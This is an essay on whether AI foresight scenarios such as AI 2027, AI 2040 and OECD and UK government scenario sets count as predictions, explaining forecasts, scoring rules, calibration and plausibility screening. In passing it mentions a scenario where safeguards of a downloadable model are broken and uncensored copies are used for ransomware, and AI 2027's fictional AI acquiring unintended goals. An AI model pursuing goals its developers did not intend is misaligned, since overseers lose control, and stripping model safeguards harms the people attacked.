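# Can foresight exercises about transformative technologies predict the future, or only inform anticipatory governance?

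## What AI foresight exercises are and what their authors claim for them

A foresight exercise is an organised attempt to think through how the future may go, usually by building scenarios with experts. A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with its steps and causes. Military planners, oil companies and climate scientists have used scenarios for decades, and in the last few years governments, institutes and research groups have begun to publish scenarios of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may develop. They write mainly for policymakers, who must settle laws, budgets and treaties before anyone knows how capable AI systems will become. Most say that their scenarios are not predictions, though a few openly try to predict.

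Forecasts and projections are easy to confuse with scenarios. A forecast is a checkable statement about a future event or quantity, normally with a probability or a range. A projection is a statement of what would follow if certain assumptions held, with no claim that they will. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give an example of a projection in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the first year of their AI scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if that pace continued, AI would go from fully automating programming to superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) between late 2027 and mid-2029. They did not offer those dates as a forecast, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and so did not expect the pace to continue.

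Many foresight exercises are presented as serving anticipatory governance, which means building society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while it can still be steered. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) gives a definition of foresight typical of the field, in which experts explore multiple plausible futures and develop strategies that help organisations and governments prepare. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Anticipating futures*, an interdisciplinary review from the University of Southampton, that looking ahead need not involve predicting the future, only being ready for it.

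### From nuclear war to climate policy

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, brought scenarios into policy work in the 1950s. He wanted to know how a nuclear war might start, run and end. No two nuclear powers had fought one, so he had no past cases to draw on and wrote out imagined sequences of moves instead. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to decision points, the moments when a choice changes which futures remain possible. The same book also made forecasts, listing a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the century ended. RAND still runs exercises in this tradition. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 games in which participants had to deal with an economic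 upheaval caused by advanced AI.

Pierre Wack and colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business in the early 1970s. In some of their scenarios, oil-exporting countries restricted supply and forced up the price, which is roughly what happened in October 1973. The episode made scenario planning famous. Looking back in 1985, Wack emphasized changing how Shell's managers saw the world, though some people remember the episode as a prediction that came true.

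Climate researchers began using scenarios because future warming depends on emissions, and emissions depend on a century of population growth, wealth and politics, which nobody can forecast with much confidence. They write several contrasting accounts of how societies might develop, attach numbers to each, and run climate models on the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, described the scenarios in its 2000 special report on emissions as neither predictions nor forecasts, a disclaimer that today's AI scenarios repeat almost word for word.

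The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, lists work by RAND, Shell and the IPCC among the models for its AI scenarios. It also lists "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 story by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, which it says differs from the others. The story follows a single detailed timeline rather than a set of alternatives.

### Scenarios as possibilities

Authors offer an exploratory scenario as one of several plausible futures, without claiming that it will happen. Three recent sets of AI scenarios are exploratory.

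In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, aimed at policymakers. They range from a plateau, in which AI companies exhaust the supply of good training data and investors lose patience, to a rapid take-off, in which AI systems speed up their own development. Each scenario has two endings. In one ending of the plateau, AI tools are cheap and modest, and people have had time to get used to them. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a freely downloadable model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them to flood small firms and town governments with ransomware. The think tank says that the scenarios are "not predictive" and should inform anticipatory governance by showing plausible trajectories and critical decision points.

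In February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which gives governments four scenarios: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it stalls, the AI systems of 2030 can quickly do tasks that would take a person hours, but they make mistakes and need a lot of human support. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals by themselves. The team call the scenarios plausible but uncertain, "not predictions", and decline to assign them probabilities.

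The UK's Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 to replace a set of scenarios it had first developed in 2023. The office worked with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, and intends the five new scenarios as a common baseline for planning in every department. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and existing security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while competing developers neglect safety. The scenarios deliberately leave out anything the UK government might do about AI, so that officials can add a policy of their own and consider how it would fare in each future, a procedure known as stress-testing. According to the foreword, the scenarios "are not predictions", and the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*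 described the earlier set in the same way. The office also put estimates of likelihood outside the project's scope.

### Scenarios as best guesses

A predictive scenario is one that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit led by Kokotajlo, who had by then left the AI company OpenAI. *AI 2027* describes events period by period from mid-2025. A fictional American company, racing a Chinese rival, automates its own AI research, and over the course of 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team wrote for a wide public and planned prizes for rival scenarios. Vice President JD Vance read it,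 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Unlike the three sets above, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* states in its web introduction, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Its notes include numerical forecasts that anyone can check, such as that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, by mid-2025.

Still, the label needs some care. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They could therefore think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think that it would probably arrive later. The team wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so it is closer to an exploratory scenario inside a predictive one. Their forecasts have also changed since the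 story was published, so the story alone does not show what they expect now. By November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had brought their dates forward again and thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed things down.

### Scenarios as recommendations

A prescriptive scenario describes what its writers think should happen. Planners have long used a related technique, which Townend and colleagues call backcasting. The planner starts from a desired outcome and works out what would have to happen to reach it.

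The AI Futures Project turned to this kind of scenario in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The team's announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It has six authors and addresses governments, above all those of the United States and China. In the scenario, the two countries agree on a slowdown that each can verify, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that will probably not listen.

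They do forecast other things. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once someone writes out, step by step, what carrying them out would involve. The team call this test "scenario scrutiny", and it only works if the steps are realistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains the rule they followed. The story stipulates that American leaders choose wisely, but everyone else, including China, has to behave believably. The stipulated part is a recommendation, and the rest is a series of conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a named event or policy comes first. The page description of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website, "a detailed forecast and recommendation", is more precise about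 this than the blog post.

### Three questions in one

"Not a prediction" can mean several things. Özcan and colleagues mean that they are not betting on a single outcome. Hobbs and colleagues cite the uncertainty about AI's path and the low confidence of the experts they consulted, which seems to imply that nobody is in a position to predict. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools, which suggests that their value does not lie in coming true. These positions answer different questions: whether a scenario contains any claim that could turn out false, whether anyone could have good grounds for that claim in advance, and whether the scenario's use in policy depends on its being right.

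The answers need not agree, even for one project. *AI 2027* aims for concrete predictions so that people can judge years later who was right. It also calls this task impossible and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. It still considers the attempt worthwhile because, as when the US military games out a conflict over Taiwan, the exercise brings up questions and connections that people had missed. So its claims can clearly turn out to be false, it is hesitant about the grounds for them, and it suggests that the exercise can be at least partly useful even if they are wrong.

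Exploratory scenarios seem hard to prove false. By the end of 2030 everyone will be able to see whether AI progress stalled, but in their OECD scenarios Hobbs and colleagues said only that it plausibly might, and it is hard to say what could refute that. The institutions that publish these scenarios also make direct claims about the future, however. The Government Office for Science finds that "AI capabilities will continue to increase" and that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* concludes that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely, which is a judgement of probability. Hobbs and colleagues hold that the evidence cannot rule out a plateau at about the level of late 2025, which conflicts with the Government Office for Science's finding. The conflict is partly verbal, since the Government Office for Science counts new ways of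 packaging existing systems as gains in capability, while the OECD team counts them as the spread of existing capabilities. Some of it looks real, and a reader who trusted both reports' disclaimers would not think to look for it.

A claim can be checkable and still be a blind guess, so whether it has grounds is a separate question. The argument that such claims have no grounds rests on deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. The Government Office for Science holds that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve it. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that much of their story is guesswork, but they do not regard all of it as equally weak. Up to the end of 2026, they could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. After that, in their story, AI begins to accelerate AI research, and they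 trust their trend lines much less. If they are right, one scenario can have decent grounds in its early chapters and poor ones later. Exploratory authors face the same question, because anyone who sets aside a possible future as implausible is relying on some knowledge of how the future can go.

Stress-testing a policy against a scenario can be useful even if the scenario never happens, because it can expose real weaknesses in the policy. Suppose a ministry tests its retraining scheme against the mass displacement of workers in the "Transformation Economy" scenario and finds that the scheme would run out of money in a year. But the ministry cannot fix every weakness that five scenarios reveal, and it would struggle to choose among them without asking which futures are more likely.

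*AI 2040* is a recommendation, but it still depends heavily on accurate estimates. Its proposed slowdown is safe only if neither country can secretly build a dangerous system in the meantime. Alexander reports that the team estimates inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculates that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. If the hidden share were ten times as large, that government might gain the advantage much sooner, possibly within the decade of slowdown at the centre of the plan.

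## What makes a scenario a prediction

To tell whether a scenario contains predictions, it is more useful to examine its claims one at a time than to rely on its label.

A claim about the future, even a wild guess, is a prediction if it meets three conditions. It rules out some outcomes, so events could make it false. It has a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. And its author gives it some degree of belief, which may fall well short of certainty.

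Other writers use the words differently. In a chapter of *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, 2020), Myriam Dunn Cavelty uses "predicting" to mean calculating the likelihood and harm of specific dangers, and "forecasting" to mean composing plausible stories about the long term. Most people would call those stories exploratory scenarios.

### Five test cases

Suppose an astrologer writes that readers born in late April will face a challenge at work this week. Almost any week would fit, and the astrologer hasn't said what counts as a challenge, so the horoscope fails the first two conditions even if the astrologer sincerely believes it. Writing that a particular reader will lose her job by Friday would be a prediction, even if the astrologer had no grounds for it.

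A weather forecast meets all three conditions. The US National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines a 20% chance of precipitation as a one-in-five chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at a given point during a stated period of one to twelve hours. The claim that rain will fall turns out true or false, and the percentage is the forecaster's degree of belief in it, so a dry day does not show that the forecaster was wrong to say 20%, or even 80%. One day can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but a few hundred days can show that the percentages are badly off. The exact wording of the event also matters. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *probability of precipitation (POP)* explains that a percentage for a county applies at every point in the county. The chance of rain somewhere in the county may be much higher.

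A climate projection is a simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions. Its assumptions "may or may not be realized", according to the IPCC definition reproduced in *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from California's utilities regulator (CPUC), defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. A projection of three degrees of warming is therefore compatible with actual warming of two degrees. It would be wrong only if emissions followed the assumed path and warming still fell far outside the projected range. Scientists do expect emissions on that path to cause warming within that range, so the projection contains a prediction. But real emissions will never follow the path exactly, so the prediction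 may never be tested. Scientists can partly test it by rerunning the same model with the emissions that actually occurred.

A conditional forecast has the same "if", but the forecaster thinks the condition may well hold and accepts being judged if it does. For example, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues that AI could replace a company's researchers in 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments impose a pause early in 2027, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. The condition needs a resolution criterion too. Without one, the forecasters could blame any late arrival on deliberate delay, such as a company spending two extra months on safety testing, and the forecast would be very hard to refute.

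Dated, measurable forecasts are still predictions when they follow a disclaimer. The AI Futures Project concedes that much of *AI 2027* is guesswork, but then forecasts that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025 and 80%, about the level of a skilled non-expert, by early 2026. The disclaimer should lower a reader's estimate of how strongly the team believed these figures, but not to zero, because the team introduces them with "we forecast" and "we predict".

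The AI Futures Project are much less sure of another detail in their story, in which the US government brings in the leading AI company under a particular kind of contract. They admit in a note that they were "not at all confident" that this was the most likely arrangement and chose something specific for concreteness. Anyone could check whether such a contract existed, but the team believe this detail so weakly that it barely meets the third condition. A single disclaimer at the front of a document cannot accurately convey their confidence in both the contract and the test scores.

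### When the criterion is missing

Many claims about AI do not meet the resolution criterion. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. In late 2025 a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research tried to make this testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which proposes to count the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously cannot do any of the following: advance AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work of a typical research laboratory, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

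The researcher also had to guess how strongly Anthropic believed the prediction. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but the company's leaders had at other times used words such as "could", which might mean 25%. The post puts Anthropic's probability at about 50% and the researcher's own at about 6%. Even then, one result would not show much about Anthropic's judgement, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster is still wrong about half the time on 50% forecasts.

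A criterion can be clear and still be hard to apply. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of the milestones it tracks, the "Automated Coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what a company would prefer, and its own managers might disagree.

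### Scoring forecasts

Once it is known whether an event happened, a scoring rule can grade the probability a forecaster gave it. The best-known rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

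Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten claims and eight come true. The average squared error is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. A forecaster who gave all ten claims 100% would score 0.20, because each miss adds a full point to the total. One who gave them all 50% would score 0.25 whatever happened. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their honest probability.

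Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 80% if about eight in ten of the claims given 80% come true, which takes many claims to establish. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A meteorologist who says 60% on half of the days and 0% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated if it rains on 60% of the first group and none of the second. The meteorologist scores 0.12, because those forecasts separate days that may be wet from days that will be dry.

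A score should therefore be compared with what a simple rule would have scored on the same questions. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, reports a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. But if only three in ten of those questions had turned out "yes", someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and the site's forecasters would have barely beaten them.

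For quantities that have grown steadily, the natural baseline is the trend. The researcher at Redwood Research used one to judge Anthropic's date. The length of software tasks that AI systems could complete half of the time had risen steadily for several years. Extending that trend to the end of 2026 gave tasks that take a person about 16 hours, far short of the full automation of research engineering that Anthropic's date seemed to require. Similarly, a scenario writer who predicts a test score correctly deserves credit mainly for how much the prediction improved on the trend.

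### A scenario as a bundle of claims

A scenario contains dozens or hundreds of claims. In the Asterisk interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo says that people seldom forecast by telling a complete story, because one is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. He still thinks it is worth doing, partly to test whether the steps are consistent with each other.

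If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The expected number of true claims is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the chance that at least seven come true is about 88%. The scenario as a whole is therefore very likely to be wrong, but a reader who relied on its individual claims would usually be right about most of them. If nobody else could do better than a coin toss on those ten questions, the scenario is very informative.

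The claims in a real scenario usually depend on one another. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to stay fast or slow down, and each claim has a 95% chance of coming true if it stays fast and a 65% chance if it slows. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten come true rises to about 31%. If the claims were so closely linked that either all or none came true, that chance would be 80%. Dependence can also lower it. If exactly two of the ten claims always failed, with every pair equally likely to be the two that fail, all ten could never come true. In each case the expected number of true claims is still eight, because it is the sum of the ten individual probabilities, however the claims are linked.

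This works only if 80% is the overall chance of each claim, but people who write scenarios step by step tend to think of the chance of each step given the earlier ones. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described writing a history of 2022, taking it as given, writing a history of 2023 on top of it, and so on. Suppose that each of ten steps has an 80% chance if all the earlier steps have happened, and no chance otherwise. The complete story still has an 11% chance, but the expected number of true steps is only about 3.6, since the tenth step has an 11% chance by itself. Most scenarios probably lie between these two cases, because later events can often come about by another route. Even so, this dependence is a reason to trust the early parts of a story more than the late ones, even if every step looked equally likely to the writer.

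A writer who always picks the most likely next event also ends up with a story that is unlikely as a whole. With ten independent claims at 80% each, the most likely single outcome is that all ten come true, but there is about a 90% chance that at least one fails. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls a story built this way "degenerate" in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. His example is a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The writer leaves it out every month because it probably won't happen then, although there is about a 60% chance that it happens at least once in two and a half years. The *AI 2027* team tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more strange events. But each one would probably have turned out wrong and given critics an easy target.

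### Mode, median and mean

The most likely outcome can also differ from the typical one when someone forecasts a single date. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of some technology, with the more distant possibilities grouped into two dates to keep the arithmetic simple.

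| Years from now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it arrives in that year | 10% | 22% | 16% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance that it has arrived by then | 10% | 32% | 48% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

The mode is year 2. The median is year 4, when the running total passes 50%. The mean is 6.5 years. If the last 15% moved from year 20 to year 40, the mean would rise to 9.5 years, but the mode and median would not change. Someone who thinks the technology may never arrive cannot give a mean, which may be one reason forecasters mostly quote medians.

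A person with these beliefs could set a story in year 2 and truthfully call that the most likely year for the technology to arrive, while thinking there was a 68% chance it would arrive later.

Forecasts of technology often have this lopsided shape, because a project can run late by more than it can run early. Max Harms makes this point about AI in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Harms thinks a hardware breakthrough might speed AI up, but firm regulation or the collapse of civilization could slow it down by more. When Harms wrote, the curves on two forecasting sites peaked around the end of 2027 and had their medians in 2031. Harms also compares imagining the most likely next step to the planning fallacy, the habit of scheduling a project as if nothing will go wrong. Suppose a project has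 five steps, each with a 50% chance of taking six months, a 20% chance of three and a 30% chance of eighteen. A schedule that uses the most likely length for every step comes to 30 months, but the project takes 45 months on average and has only about a 17% chance of finishing on schedule.

Setting each part of a scenario to its median does not reliably produce the median outcome. The AI Futures Project can run its computer model of AI progress once with every input at its median, or thousands of times with inputs drawn at random. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the date from the single run sometimes differs significantly from the median date across the many runs.

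The AI Futures Project set *AI 2027* in roughly their modal year for artificial general intelligence, though their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. They also chose 2027 because it was about Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. His median was later by the time they published, but Lifland told AXRP that delaying the story's events by even a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

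### Families of similar futures

Nobody who writes a detailed scenario expects every detail to come true. The usual defence is that the story represents a family of similar futures, and that the writer's claim is about the family. The AI Futures Project hoped that *AI 2027* would "rhyme with reality". When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that they were claiming only that a trajectory of roughly that shape was reasonable, Lifland broadly agreed. They had tried to choose what they thought most likely for the main points, such as the dates, the role of government, and whether AI systems would end up with goals that people had not intended. They then filled in details that they considered individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the fictional AI acquires.

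Any detailed scenario would be absurd if read as a literal prediction. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertain features of the future of AI, such as which region leads and how fast capabilities spread. Together the features had 47 possible values, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each feature and used a computational method to find four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. Believing in one combination out of fifteen million would be odd, but someone could reasonably believe that the future will fall within one of the clusters. The clusters are no better as predictions than the expert opinions that went into them.

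In 2021 Kokotajlo made a more modest claim, that he knew of no similarly detailed story that was clearly more plausible. A critic could challenge this immediately by writing a better story. But events can hardly refute it, because even the best story of that length would almost certainly turn out wrong somewhere. The claim compares his story with others and gives little information about what will happen.

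The family defence does involve a prediction, but how specific it is depends on how broad the family is. If the family behind *AI 2027* were every future in which AI becomes much more capable and governments worry about it, the prediction would be nearly certain to come true. It would also come true in most of the scenarios written to contradict *AI 2027*.

A family of scenarios is too wide to support a claim if the author and the author's critics would give it about the same probability. An author might narrow the family to futures in which AI takes over AI research before 2029 and superintelligence follows within two years, and give it a probability of 40% where a sceptic gives it 4%. If one of those futures happens, it favours the author's view of AI over the sceptic's by ten to one, so the claim has plenty of content even though the author thought it would probably fail. For the wide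 family, the author might say 99% and the sceptic 95%, so the outcome they both expect would do almost nothing to settle their disagreement.

The author also needs to specify beforehand which futures would count as a match, because any future resembles any story in some respects, and it is easy to pick out the resemblances afterwards. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI agents that could use a computer and hold a conversation arrived in 2025, after companies had trained language models to play games such as Diplomacy. Agents of that sort did arrive, but companies had trained them on problems in coding, mathematics and web research. In his interview with Asterisk, Kokotajlo counted the arrival as correct and the route as "totally wrong". That seems fair, because he marked them separately. A reader judging the story as a whole could have called it right or wrong, depending on whether a match required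 only the arrival of agents or also the training on games.

Exploratory scenarios come in sets, and a set can cover a wide range of outcomes even when each scenario is specific. The OECD's four scenarios together cover nearly every pace that AI progress could take by 2030, so the set rules out almost nothing. Each scenario alone rules out a good deal but has no probability attached. An official could add one, for example by giving a stall a one-in-ten chance, but would still need a rule for telling a stall from a slowdown to make the scenario a prediction.

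## What it means to call a scenario plausible

Teams that write exploratory scenarios decline to say how likely each one is, but they do claim that each is plausible. They intend this claim to separate the few futures that deserve a minister's time from the many others that anyone could invent. Scenario builders treat plausibility as a requirement but do not agree on what it means or how to apply it, as Urueña López observes in *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019). The futures that a team rejected, and its reasons for rejecting them, are good evidence of what the team meant by the word.

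### From hundreds of combinations to five stories

The Centre for Future Generations and the Government Office for Science both built their scenario sets using morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the mid-twentieth century. The analyst lists the uncertain features of a problem, gives each a few possible values, writes out every combination and removes those whose values do not fit together. The method can handle many uncertainties at once, whereas simpler exercises combine only two to get four futures.

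The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 uncertain developments that could each change major decisions, such as where to invest billions of dollars. It kept nine that it considered roughly independent of one another. It set aside some of the others because they matter mainly through what they cause, such as a global recession or a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and some because they are mostly effects, such as mass unemployment. The nine were:

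- AI agents that can do routine office tasks
- AI that can speed up AI research at least threefold
- safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse
- a reliable way to make very capable systems share their developers' goals, called "scalable alignment"
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- a single developer at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful models that anyone can download
- a government-backed AI race between the United States and China
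- a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions to restrict the most advanced AI.

The think tank treated each of the nine developments as either happening or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of developments that it could reject, and struck out every combination containing one. It published four of these rules for rejecting combinations, which rest on different kinds of judgement.

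One rule excludes a race between the United States and China in which AI cannot yet speed up AI research. The think tank calls this unrealistic because, without the gains from automated research, AI "would likely not escalate as a national security priority". This is a debatable judgement of likelihood. The think tank counts government projects of more than ten billion dollars on each side as a race, and two governments might spend that much just because they feared automated research was coming.

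Another rule removes futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The think tank left out this combination "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set had to stay small. The code printed beside the rule picks out the opposite combination, which looks like a mistake. The team also judged futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment less relevant and dropped them, reasoning that alignment is a less pressing problem when AI is weaker.

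The remaining rule rests partly on a judgement about the AI industry, not on logic alone. It removes futures in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone, America leads China by less than a year, and no multilateral agreement exists. The first two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but not if it is Chinese or European. The rule therefore also depends on the assumption that no developer outside the United States will get a year ahead.

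Together the four rules remove 302 of the 512 combinations and leave 210. The two rules about relevance would remove 224 by themselves, so the team excluded only 78 purely because it thought them contradictory or unrealistic.

Since 210 stories would still be far too many, the team sorted similar combinations into at most ten groups. They did not write a separate story when changing one development made no real difference to the decisions a policymaker would face. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. The first draft of the arms race scenario assumed that the race would end in open conflict. After the feedback, the team added an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff.

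The Government Office for Science used a shorter method in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. Its team chose five uncertainties, including how capable and how safe AI would be, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The other eight had also been judged plausible, so a scenario's absence from the final five does not mean that officials thought it unlikely.

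A team can also exclude a future when it chooses the range of each scale, before it combines any scores. In its 2026 set, the office scores AI capability from 1 to 5, and even a score of 1 means systems "substantially more capable" than those of mid-2026, so no combination of scores can describe a future in which AI progress stopped then.

### Is plausibility probability under another name?

One objection to these procedures is that scenario teams exclude some futures because they are too unlikely, so a published set rests on judgements of probability, whatever disclaimer accompanies it. If the objection is sound, "plausible" is only a vague way to say "probable enough", and the teams are making forecasts in a form that nobody can check.

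When a foresight team leaves a future out of its scenarios, it does not necessarily deny that the future could happen. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, state that their four OECD scenarios are not a complete list of the plausible ones.

Teams do not generally remove futures for being too unlikely. Most of the combinations that the Centre for Future Generations struck out would have been removed for irrelevance alone. But judgments of relevance can also depend on likelihood. A large asteroid strike in 2028 would matter enormously to AI policy, yet teams leave it out because it is so improbable. This shows that teams exclude futures below a certain probability, however important they would be.

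The philosopher Gregor Betz offers scenario writers a way to avoid probabilities. *What's the worst case?* (2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between cases where people can foresee what will happen, only the probabilities, or only the possibilities. Betz argues that nobody can reliably assign probabilities to outcomes in some systems, such as the global climate, and asks how anyone could then justify a claim about what is possible, including the worst case. According to possibilism, calling a future possible means only that it is consistent with everything known at the time.

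A claim of that kind can be wrong. An engineer could refute it, without estimating a probability, by showing that the scenario needed more electricity than the world could generate by 2030. But consistency is a very weak test. Nothing known in 2025 contradicted an AI race without automated research, so a strict possibilist would have to restore that future, along with nearly all the others that the think tank removed. A scenario in which a discovery next month made today's computer chips obsolete would also pass, because past experience makes it unlikely but doesn't contradict it. Possibilism can explain why a scenario is allowed into a set, but not why a team chose those five out of hundreds.

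*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) sets a stricter standard, under which a scenario is plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". This would exclude the miraculous chip. Although such evidence comes in degrees, it doesn't measure how likely the scenario is, because evidence that something can happen differs from evidence that it will. For example, a country's nuclear arsenal is excellent evidence that it could launch an attack tomorrow, but hardly any evidence that it will.

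Judgments of plausibility must also apply to broad types of future rather than complete stories, because every detailed story is very improbable. A team that screened complete stories by probability would have to reject all of them, including the ones it published.

*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) tentatively suggests that distinctions scenario planners had accepted for decades are partly unproductive, and that loosening them could lead to new ways of producing scenarios. In practice, judgments of plausibility and probability do mix. Most of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected AI in 2030 to resemble the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, but considered a much wider range plausible. The team also listed reasons to doubt each scenario. They doubted a stall because some advances in algorithms were likely by 2030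 and further training was likely to bring at least small gains, which together would make a stall unlikely. They still called it plausible because the evidence could not rule it out, which is close to what a possibilist would say.

Urueña López distinguishes between using plausibility to limit a set of futures and using it to help people think about them. A group can argue about whether a future is plausible without giving it a probability, and doing so makes the group bring out its assumptions. Feedback led the think tank, for example, to question its assumption that an arms race ends in open conflict. In *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues likewise recommend that companies use plausible scenarios to rethink their strategies rather than to predict. But a minister who receives the finished set of scenarios did not hear the argument that produced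 it, and can question the screening only if the team publishes its reasons, as the Centre for Future Generations did.

The objection is therefore partly right, because a team that drops a future as unrealistic makes a rough judgement of its probability. If the team thinks the futures it dropped for this reason have a combined chance of 5%, it must give everything else 95%. But it has not said how that 95% divides among the scenarios it published and the many futures it left out for other reasons.

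### What could refute a set of scenarios

Even a coarse judgement about what is realistic can turn out wrong. The Centre for Future Generations excluded as unrealistic the possibility that the United States and China would each begin a ten-billion-dollar race before AI could speed up AI research. If that happened, it would not prove that the think tank had been unreasonable, since unlikely things do happen, but several such events would suggest that it had ruled out too much.

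A set of scenarios is harder to refute by pointing to what it includes. If the world of 2030 matched none of the OECD's four scenarios, that would refute a claim that they cover every plausible future, but Hobbs and colleagues do not make that claim. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of its five scenarios or to move from one to another. Those five scenarios contain so many elements that almost any future would fit.

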